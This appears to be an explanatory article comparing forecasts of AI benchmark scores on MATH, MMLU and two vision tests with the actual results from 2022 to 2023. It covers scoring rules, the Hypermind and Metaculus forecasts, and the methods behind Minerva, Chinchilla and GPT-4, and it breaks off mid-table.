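# Forecasts of MATH, MMLU and other language model benchmarks compared with the results

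## The benchmarks, the forecasters and how a forecast is scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Since 2021 several groups have asked people to forecast benchmark scores. Most of the questions are about the state of the art on a given date, which is the highest score that any system has credibly reached by then. A benchmark score is a narrow measure, and a high one does not necessarily mean that a system is useful outside the test. But forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than most predictions about AI, because once the date arrives anyone can look up the score and compare it with the forecast.

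Many of these forecasts concern two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Both test language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, led the work on both benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, co-authored both papers and later commissioned the first forecasts.

### What the tests ask

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with 5,000 set aside as the test. The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, paraphrased here, someone has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must find how many different pairs they could choose. The answer is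 7, because there is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of different colours. The model has to write the answer, and a program compares it with the stored one, ignoring differences of format such as 0.5 against 1/2. The program gives no credit for the working. Because there are no options to choose from, a model that guesses will score close to zero.

For a human comparison, university students had an hour to solve 20 of the test problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. These scores, 40% and 90%, serve as the human reference points for MATH. They are rough, since they come from a handful of people and 20 problems.

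The models did far worse. The best in the paper, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and extra training on mathematics, scored 6.9%. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2%. When the models wrote out their steps before answering, their accuracy fell. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in model size and calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, nearly 24 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 had. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. Their calculation was a conditional forecast, since it assumed that methods would stay the same, but it gives a fair idea of how distant a good score on MATH looked in 2021.

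MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is slightly older than MATH and tests knowledge more. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many from practice papers for real examinations. One high-school mathematics question uses three made-up units of measurement. Four of the first equal seven of the second, and five of the second equal three of the third. The test-taker must work out how many of the first equal 42 of the third. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30, and the answer is 40. In a professional medicine question, a patient has a low calcium level after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify the damaged blood vessel that explains it.

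Every MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers for exams with published figures and an educated guess for the rest.

The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about as well as chance on MMLU. The largest scored 43.9% overall, with results from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. The MMLU leaderboard, which Steinhardt (2022) reproduces in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, also lists a GPT-3 with further training at 53.9%. All these scores overstate how much the models know, because guessing alone would score about 25%. If a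 model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 43.9% then corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers.

### Who makes the forecasts

Steinhardt bought the first round of forecasts, in 2021, from Hypermind, a platform that pays its participants for accuracy. Metaculus, by contrast, is a website where anyone can enter a probability, revise it as news comes in and earn points. In *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of course notes on forecasting, Zhang and Ding distinguish platforms like Metaculus from prediction markets, where people trade shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a time-weighted median. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this median beats most of its individual users because it is less noisy and more often up to date. Comparing a crowd's median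 with one person's forecast therefore favours the crowd.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven forecasting record. Strictly, the term refers to members of a pool that the company Good Judgment Inc. maintains. Most of them qualified as top performers in the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on geopolitics that gave the title to its best 2%. Others, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, qualified through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public website that also covers geopolitics. The benchmark forecasts can help to settle whether skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to machine learning. Some writers use the term more loosely. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, applies it to any generalist with a strong record and to the Hypermind crowd.

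Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the field. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, a mix of domain experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Experts may know what laboratories are working on, and sometimes even their unpublished results. One participant in the tournament reported skipping the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. But experts often lack practice with probabilities, and Steinhardt thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

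Volunteer survey respondents have not been selected for skill or knowledge. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran over the winter of 2024–25. After filtering, it had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The sample probably over-represents people who expect fast progress, and its accuracy is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would have predicted.

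### From a distribution to a score

Most of these contests ask for a probability distribution over possible scores, which a forecaster can write as a list of percentiles. In July 2022 Steinhardt put the 10th percentile for the MATH record a year later at 55%, the median at 73% and the 90th percentile at 90%. This meant a one in ten chance of a record below 55% and the same chance of one above 90%.

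To see how such a forecast is judged, suppose that two people forecast next June's best score on some test. Both draw a bell curve with its median at 50%, but the more confident one uses a standard deviation of 5 points and the other uses 10. In June the best score turns out to be 62%.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 50% |
| 90% interval | 42% to 58% | 34% to 66% |
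| Median error | 12 points too low | 12 points too low |
| Result inside the interval? | No | Yes |
| Percentile of the outcome | 99.2 | 88.5 |
| Probability given to 62%, to the nearest point | 0.45% | 1.94% |
| Logarithmic score | −5.4 | −3.9 |
| Logarithmic score if the result had been 52% | −2.6 | −3.2 |

Both forecasts have the same median error, but the wide one gave a much higher probability to a result of 62%. The percentile of the outcome, which is the share of the forecaster's distribution that lies below the actual result, shows this difference. A percentile near 50 means that the median was about right, and one near 100 means that the forecast was far too low. The narrow forecaster gave a score of 62% or more less than one chance in a hundred, while the wide forecaster gave it more than one in ten.

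Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the result, and for 90% intervals it should be about 90%. One miss proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in ten. With ten independent questions, though, such a forecaster would miss four or more only about one time in eighty. Benchmark questions are rarely independent, because a single strong new model can raise several scores at once. Misses on MATH and MMLU in the same year are therefore weaker evidence of poor calibration than two unrelated misses.

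An organiser who wants to rank or pay forecasters needs a single score for each forecast. If that score is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, exaggerating can raise it on average. Zhang and Ding point out that someone who believes there is a 60% chance of snow should then report 100%. That earns 0.6 points on average, while an honest 60% earns only 0.52. A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a better average score than reporting the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

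The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for complete certainty in the right answer and falls without limit as that probability goes to zero. Suppose that somebody believes an event has probability p and reports x. The score they can expect is

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

The slope of the expected score with respect to x is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is positive when x is below p, zero at x = p and negative above it. The expected score is therefore highest when the forecaster reports p, the probability they believe. The person who believes there is a 60% chance of snow expects an average score of −0.67 from reporting 60% and −0.98 from reporting 90%.

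For a quantity such as a benchmark score, Metaculus grades a forecast by the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the result. The table uses the probability of the one-point band around 62% in place of that height. The wide forecast scores better when the result is 62%, but the narrow one would have scored better at 52%. The score doesn't depend on where the rest of the probability lies, as the LessWrong article *Scoring Rules* notes, so two people who gave the outcome the same probability get the same score even if one of them also thought wildly different results likely. Some statisticians therefore prefer the continuous ranked probability score, which also takes distance from the outcome into account.

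The other common rule is the Brier score, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) use in *ForecastBench* for yes-or-no questions. It is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The Brier score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes less severely than the logarithmic score does. If an event happens after one person gave it 10% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, while their logarithmic scores are −2.3 and −4.6. The choice of rule can therefore matter a good deal for benchmark results that nearly everyone thought unlikely.

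All of this assumes that forecasters want the best average score. If a contest pays only the top few, a bold forecast that is probably wrong may still give a forecaster the best chance of finishing first.

The date of a forecast also matters. On Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021), the crowd's median at the close was 95.05%, only 0.25 percentage points above the result of 94.8%. But participants could revise their answers from December 2021 until the last day, by which time they had three years of published results to look at. Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole life of a question, so a late correction improves the score only slightly.

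### Percentage points and log-odds

Errors in percentage points are easy to read but can mislead near the ends of the scale. If one forecast is 45% and the result is 55%, and another forecast is 85% and the result is 95%, both forecasts are ten points too low. In the first case, the best system fails on 45 questions in a hundred instead of the expected 55, which is 18% fewer failures. In the second, it fails on 5 instead of the expected 15, which is two-thirds fewer.

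Log-odds measure this difference. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A rise from 45% to 55% moves the log-odds from −0.20 to 0.20, a change of 0.40. A rise from 85% to 95% moves them from 1.73 to 2.94, a change of 1.21, or about three times as much. The scale also stretches differences near zero, so a forecast of 5% against a result of 15% misses by 1.21 too. Benchmark scores often climb slowly, then fast, then slowly again. A logistic curve has that shape and becomes a straight line in log-odds, which makes the scale useful for extrapolation.

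The log-odds scale also distorts some scores. Errors in a test's answer key can put the highest achievable score below 100%, and log-odds then exaggerate small differences near the top. On a multiple-choice test like MMLU, scores near 25% mostly reflect guessing, and raw log-odds don't correct for this.

### What counts as the result

Forecasting questions are resolved, or settled, by rules written in advance, so a forecaster can be right about the technology and still lose points. The yearly MATH and MMLU questions, which Steinhardt quotes, had a deadline of 30 June. The score had to appear in a published paper or an official announcement from a company's laboratory, but the model did not have to be public. On MATH, developers could train a model on anything except the test set, and the model could write out its working. On MMLU, the rules excluded any model trained specifically on MMLU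 data. Steinhardt decided doubtful cases on MATH while also forecasting the result, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy".

Each of these clauses can change the outcome. A deadline one day earlier would have excluded the MATH record of June 2022, which appeared on the closing day. The requirement of a published score for a single model affected the MMLU result that summer. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Google's Minerva was much stronger in the science and mathematics subjects. Steinhardt calculated that substituting Minerva's results for Chinchilla's in those subjects would give a score of 74.2%. The record remained 67.5% because nobody had built and tested such a combined system.

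The official 2023 result on MATH was 69.6%, from the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The paper also included a better method of picking among a model's candidate answers, which scored about ten points higher according to Steinhardt, but that result did not count because the rules did not allow the method's training data.

There was a sharper argument over whether models could use tools. A paper from August 2023 reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It came too late for that year's deadline, but a reader asked whether such results would count, since nothing in the Metaculus question seemed to forbid them. One of the people who had collected the human scores said they would not, because the students had worked without calculators, which the competitions ban, and because a short script can try a thousand candidate answers and keep the one that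 fits, which no longer tests problem-solving. The objection is reasonable, but the restriction was in a comment from early 2022 on another Metaculus question, where a forecaster could easily miss it.

A model's score also depends on how its answers are graded. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, a page on the hardest tier of the dataset, describes three ways to grade the same answers: matching the text, checking with algebra software whether two expressions are equal, and asking another language model to judge. A strict text match can mark 2.5 wrong if the answer key has 5/2. Published results can also be corrected later. Epoch AI first gave the 2025 outcome on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey had been 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast's error.

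## The 2021 Hypermind contest and its first result in June 2022

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the state of the art on four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Participants on Hypermind had until the end of September to predict the best scores on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. For June 2022, nine months after the deadline, the crowd predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best score was 50.3%.

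### How the contest worked

One of the vision benchmarks, Something Something v2, tests whether a model can recognise simple actions that people perform with everyday objects in short videos. The other measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has made small changes to the pixels to fool it. Steinhardt treated robust accuracy as a safety property and the other three benchmarks as measures of capability.

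Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates. Two further questions, about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use, brought the total to $30,000. Later dates had larger prizes, with $3,000 in all for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. Steinhardt estimated that there were 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each benchmark and date. If Hypermind divided the $3,000 for 2022 equally among the six questions, the average participant could expect about $8 for a June 2022 forecast of MATH.

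Steinhardt later wrote that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had funded the forecasts, probably by paying Hypermind directly. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a March 2021 contract of $147,180 for forecasts on AI development. This contract probably covered the contest, although the grant page doesn't mention it. Steinhardt guessed that without this funding, the group would have hired Good Judgment's superforecasters instead.

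Participants competed for a fixed sum, so explaining their reasoning helped their rivals. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, complained that this left the question pages with very little discussion. He published his own forecasts and reasoning anyway, which makes him the best-documented participant.

### The crowd as optimists

In 2021 the crowd's forecasts for MATH looked bold. The crowd predicted a score of 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The best system at the time had scored 6.9%, and Steinhardt thought most people would get less than half of the problems right.

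Steinhardt had expected MATH to remain hard for some time, and described the forecast of more than 50% by 2025 as a big update. He wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved half of the problems and more so by one that solved 80%. The crowd's trend implied 80% by about 2028, which seemed "wild" to him, and he wanted to know how the forecasters had arrived at it. (The best score had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Metaculus.)

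Lifland had similar doubts. He called MATH an extremely challenging dataset, and his forecasts were slower than the crowd's on every question about the speed of progress, including those on MATH and MMLU. He also thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to the crowd because, as far as he could tell, anyone could enter the contest.

So two well-informed people who wrote down their views at the time both thought that the crowd was expecting too much.

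### The results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast, in points | The same in log-odds | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | Yes |

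The MATH forecast was by far the worst. The crowd expected a gain of about 6 points over the old record, but the actual gain was 43. The crowd had expected this much progress to take almost four years, and it took less than one. The 2022 result was close to the median forecast for 2025 and well inside the forecast range for that year, which ran from about 40% to 60%.

DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021, according to the leaderboard in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. That was already above the forecast for June 2022, little more than two months after entries closed. In March 2022 DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, passed the June 2023 forecast of 63.4%.

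Two of the four results fell outside the 90% intervals. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two only about one time in twenty. The questions were not fully independent, since both misses concerned language models in the same nine months. But the misses had somewhat different causes, as the next two parts show, and the MATH result was far enough into the tail to count against the forecast on its own.

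Robust accuracy was the only benchmark on which the crowd's forecast was too high. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety was advancing slowly. The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from one benchmark and the error was less than 4 points, which the forecasters had allowed for. The forecast for Something Something v2 was too low by a similar amount, and both results lay towards the edges of the crowd's distributions. The contest does show that forecasters weren't pessimistic about all of machine learning, since their large errors were about language models.

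### How Chinchilla set the MMLU record

The improvement on MMLU came from using a fixed amount of computing power more effectively. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla, notes that developers had been making their models larger while training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepMind's researchers used more than 400 training runs to estimate how best to divide computing power between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. They concluded that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was much too big for the computing power used to train it. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computing power but had 70 billion parameters and learned from four times as much text.

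Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU in the paper and 67.5% on the leaderboard used to settle the question. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. So the progress in mathematics on MATH does not explain the MMLU record.

The paper also lists the contest's forecasts for June 2022 and June 2023 next to Chinchilla's score, and notes that the model had beaten the "expert forecast" for 2023. That label is generous, because the forecasts came from 73 people on a platform open to anyone, and probably few of them were experts in machine learning.

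### How Minerva reached 50% on MATH

Google's Minerva model held the MATH record. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it from an existing model in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Their tests of the intermediate versions show roughly how much most of the steps contributed.

| Parameters | PaLM (the starting model) | Minerva, one answer per problem | Minerva, majority vote |
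|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The starting point was PaLM, a general language model that Google had announced in April 2022. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8% on MATH. This was only slightly better than the old record of 6.9%, even though PaLM was hundreds of times larger than the model that set it.

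Google then made Minerva by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical writing, a little under half from web pages that contained formulas and the rest from scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explain in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, that the usual procedures for cleaning web text often strip out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. Minerva's procedure removed most of the web code but kept the formulas whole. The largest Minerva scored 33.6% with a single answer per problem. The gain of almost 25 points was the largest of any step, and it didn't depend on size, since even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, beat the largest PaLM.

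Minerva also wrote out its working. The prompt for each new problem began with four other problems and their worked solutions, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. One test problem asks where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 that passes through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. Minerva gave the slope as 4, wrote y − 10 = 4(x − 5), simplified this to y = 4x − 10 and set x to zero to get −10.

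The effect of the written steps is hard to estimate because Lewkowycz and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, apparently for PaLM too, and give no MATH score without it. The technique had helped PaLM a great deal on other tests. Steinhardt put the gain at about 40 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and between 5 and 25 points on the rest.

The last step was a majority vote. The researchers had the largest model generate 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness in each, and took the most common final answer. This raised the score from 33.6%, with one solution per problem, to 50.3%. Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually only one right answer. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and no wrong answer turns up in more than 10%, a single attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost certainly be the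 most common over 64 attempts. Voting doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake.

The 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% by voting, but at least one of its 256 attempts reached the right answer on 84.5% of the problems. Some of those were lucky guesses. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that the model had found a properly reasoned solution to more than 68% of the problems.

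Minerva passed 40% on MATH with 62 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need about 10^24 times as many if methods didn't change. New methods arrived within a year and a half, and none was very complicated.

The papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting all appeared after the contest closed to entries in September 2021, and PaLM did not yet exist. Participants could hardly have predicted that particular combination. They could more reasonably have expected somebody to try the obvious things, such as training a large model on a lot of mathematics, which nobody had yet done and reported on MATH.

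Some of the test problems are on the web, but memorisation is an unlikely explanation for Minerva's gain of more than 40 points. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the largest majorities in its voting, searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar text, and found none of the problems in the closest matches. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, and the model did about as well on the new versions as on the originals, though both samples were small.

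A smaller caveat is that some of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. From a sample of 100 problems, the researchers estimated that this was true of about 8% of the 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers, and 30% at the hardest level.

### A record on the last day

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The best published score before that day was 6.9%, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues. If Google had waited until 1 July, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

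This makes the size of the official error partly a matter of luck, but the forecast still underestimated what a publicly available model could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran MATH on davinci-002, then the latest language model OpenAI offered to the public. It scored 19.1%, well above the crowd's median, though nobody had published that score before.

A single strong paper could raise the record a lot, and without one the record might not move at all. So a sensible forecast in September 2021 would have put a good deal of probability close to 7%, to cover the possibility that nobody published anything better, and spread the rest over a long tail of much higher scores. Its median might well have been near 12.7%. The forecasters' serious mistake was leaving so little probability for a score like 50%.

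### Whether the contest itself was to blame

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasts were bad because of flaws in the contest rather than because progress was surprising. The prizes were small, the interface was restrictive and the participants may not have been very good forecasters.

An average payout of $20, or $8 on the estimate above, doesn't pay for much research. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, for a separate forecast of MATH from Samotsvety Forecasting, a team with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety's 75th percentile for the state of the art in 2026 was about 50%, meaning it gave only a one in four chance of a higher score by then, but Minerva reached that level in 2022.

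Samotsvety's forecast was for a different date, so it can't show exactly how unlikely the team would have thought the 2022 result. Steinhardt presumed that the result would have been much further into the tail. If the team's 75th percentile was about 50%, its median must have been lower than that, and therefore below the Hypermind crowd's median of 52% for June 2025. The well-paid specialists were more pessimistic than the poorly paid crowd, so larger prizes seem unlikely to have solved the problem.

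The complaint about the interface has more substance. Hypermind limited the standard deviation forecasters could enter, and the limit varied from question to question for no obvious reason. Lifland objected in 2021, before any results were in. He asked readers to focus mostly on his medians, because he would have made all of his distributions substantially wider if he could. Another participant recalled the same limit in a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, and suspected that Hypermind's display of the current score had also led less informed forecasters to make lower forecasts.

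A bell curve centred on the MMLU forecast of 57.1% would have needed a standard deviation of a little over 6 points for its 90% interval to include the result. The limit may well have ruled out even that modest spread. For MATH, the standard deviation would have had to be about 23 points. A bell curve that wide around 12.7% gives a probability of nearly 30% to scores below zero, so no reasonable person would have entered it. The MATH question needed a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail, and Lifland could not find a way to enter one.

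After the results, Steinhardt cited Lifland as a superforecaster whose MATH prediction had been even further off than the crowd's and who had not complained about the interface on that question. Lifland replied in the comments that he was not strictly a superforecaster and that the chart in Steinhardt's post showed his forecast for a different question, though his MATH forecast was hardly better. On MATH he had not used the full spread that Hypermind allowed. With a more flexible tool he would have given more weight to high scores, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU he gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's. In his notes from the time, he had questioned the limit on the standard deviation ("Why is the max SD so low???").

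Samotsvety's forecast is a useful comparison because the team used Elicit, which did not restrict the shape of the distribution. Hypermind's interface probably explains part of the failure on MMLU but little of the failure on MATH. It cannot explain the low medians, because a forecaster who expected a long upper tail but could not draw one had, if anything, a reason to move the whole curve up.

Lifland has a strong forecasting record. In *Personal Forecasting Retrospective 2020 2022*, published after the results, he reported ranking ninth overall on Metaculus and first on INFER, another forecasting platform. He finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round of the Hypermind contest, though that ranking probably includes people who answered only some of the questions. He was slightly above average even though his MATH and MMLU forecasts were far off, because most of the others' were too. Lifland was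 a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the team's may not be independent evidence.

Steinhardt was later less sure about the Hypermind forecasters. He wrote that they had not seemed very good at AI questions, or had not tried very hard. He still thought that progress had been surprising, because the specialists he had hired as a check were surprised too.

The mistake may have been avoidable, even though skilled people made it. Lifland thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements were available once GPT-3 had drawn people into the field, and had given too little weight to how quickly scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models overtook humans in about a year and a half. In the discussion of the results, Owain Evans, an AI researcher, offered an even closer precedent. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply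 the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Evans argued that because so few methods had been tried on MATH, forecasters should have given even a score of 80% by June 2022 a probability above 5%, though he admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

Lifland changed his wider views as a result, though not dramatically. He raised his probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He also cautioned against reading too much into two benchmarks, because an earlier review of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters there expected more progress than occurred.

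### Whether researchers would have done better

Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would have been even further off than the crowd. He acknowledged that no researchers had registered predictions in advance, so his evidence was indirect. He had expected less progress than the crowd, but he believed he expected more than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought he expected much more. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

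This is weak evidence because it depends on one researcher's impression of his colleagues. He invited any who disagreed to register forecasts for the following year. A year later he had partly changed his mind, reporting in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that AI experts who made formal predictions in 2022 appeared to have done better than generalists. He suggested that experts who volunteer to forecast may be unusually accurate, and that people take more care over a numerical prediction with money attached than over a hallway remark, the kind of expert opinion he had in mind in 2022.

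## Later forecasts of MATH and MMLU, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, about two weeks after Minerva set a record on MATH, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and encouraged other researchers to do the same. Metaculus ran questions with the same rules, and Hypermind held a new round that closed on 14 August. The best scores by 30 June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came within five points of both. The Hypermind crowd did reasonably well on MATH, but its median for MMLU was about 14 points too low.

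### The forecasts for June 2023

| Forecast | MATH median | Result minus median, in points | In log-odds | MMLU median | Result minus median, in points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, September 2021 | 21% | +48.6 | +2.15 | 63.4% | +23.0 | +1.30 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | +5.5 | +0.25 | 72.5% | +13.9 | +0.88 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | −3.4 | −0.17 | 82% | +4.4 | +0.33 |
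| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | −4.4 | −0.22 | about 83% | +3.4 | +0.26 |

The Metaculus median for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. It is consistent with Steinhardt's remark that the crowd's forecast was very similar to his.

The MATH result fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so both were close to the middle of what he expected. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, but their median forecasts were equally accurate, with an average error of 3.9 points each.

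Hypermind's participants had the most information, because their round closed four weeks after Steinhardt published his forecasts and reasons. On MATH, Steinhardt thought they had beaten him, since their distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned in July that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining Chinchilla's and Minerva's best subjects already gave 74.2%. By October 2022, eight months before the forecast's target date, Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%.

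The Hypermind crowd's error on MMLU was therefore larger than its error of 10.4 points the year before, and about twice as large in log-odds. One reader wondered whether the median included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated. Such forecasts could partly explain the MMLU error, but they can't have been common on MATH, where the median for June 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1%.

### How Steinhardt arrived at 73% and 82%

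Steinhardt's research group spent one hour listing considerations, looking up facts, writing down forecasts, and discussing and revising them. For MATH, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes several lines of reasoning, which Steinhardt combined by intuition.

He first extrapolated the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or about 2.9 points a month, and another year at that pace would bring it to 85.1%. But on other language benchmarks, gains had usually slowed after a large early jump. He guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before, which gives 71%.

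He also listed possible improvements to Minerva and estimated how many points each would add. Some estimates were little more than intuition, but others were calculated. For example, PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind's results suggested that a model with a better balance between the two would perform like a PaLM four times the size. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points, so he estimated that a fourfold increase would add about 4. Overall, Steinhardt found a gain of more than 14 points easy to imagine and one of more than 21 fairly plausible.

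The group also estimated that about 30% of Minerva's mistakes were calculation errors, which accounted for about 15 points on the test and seemed easy to fix. They also found it encouraging that the model's many attempts at a problem often included a correct solution, even when the most common answer was wrong.

Finally, Steinhardt estimated the chance of no significant progress on MATH. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers on mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Allowing for the overlap between the two groups, he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. This estimate took into account that records come in irregular jumps, which the 2021 crowd had ignored in its narrow distributions.

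All this gave him a median of 71%. He then saw that Metaculus was at 74% and raised his median to 73%, slightly further from the eventual result.

For MMLU he relied more on the trend, which he put at 1.2 points a month. He expected 75% of that pace, or 10.8 points over the year, and added it to the hypothetical combined score of 74.2% to get 85%. A second estimate, based on improvements he could foresee, gave 79.2%. His median of 82% lies between the two. If he had started from the official record of 67.5%, the same gain would have given 78.3%.

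GPT-4 set the MMLU record in March 2023, scoring 86.4% with five example questions in the prompt. It did not look up facts or use a new method of writing out its reasoning. Steinhardt had expected general scaling to matter most, and later thought he had slightly underestimated it.

### Where the gain on MATH came from

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI set the MATH record in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They started with the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text, and gave it two passes through about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. Then they had it write solutions to training problems and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. At test time it wrote many solutions to each problem, and taking the most common final answer gave the official score of 69.6%.

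In August 2023 Steinhardt went back to his list and estimated how much each factor had contributed.

| Source of improvement | Steinhardt's estimate in July 2022, in points | His accounting in August 2023, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among answers | 8 easy to imagine, up to 25 | 0, because the result that used one was not eligible |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1, because there was less of it |
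| A better balance between model size and data | About 4, if it happened | +4 |
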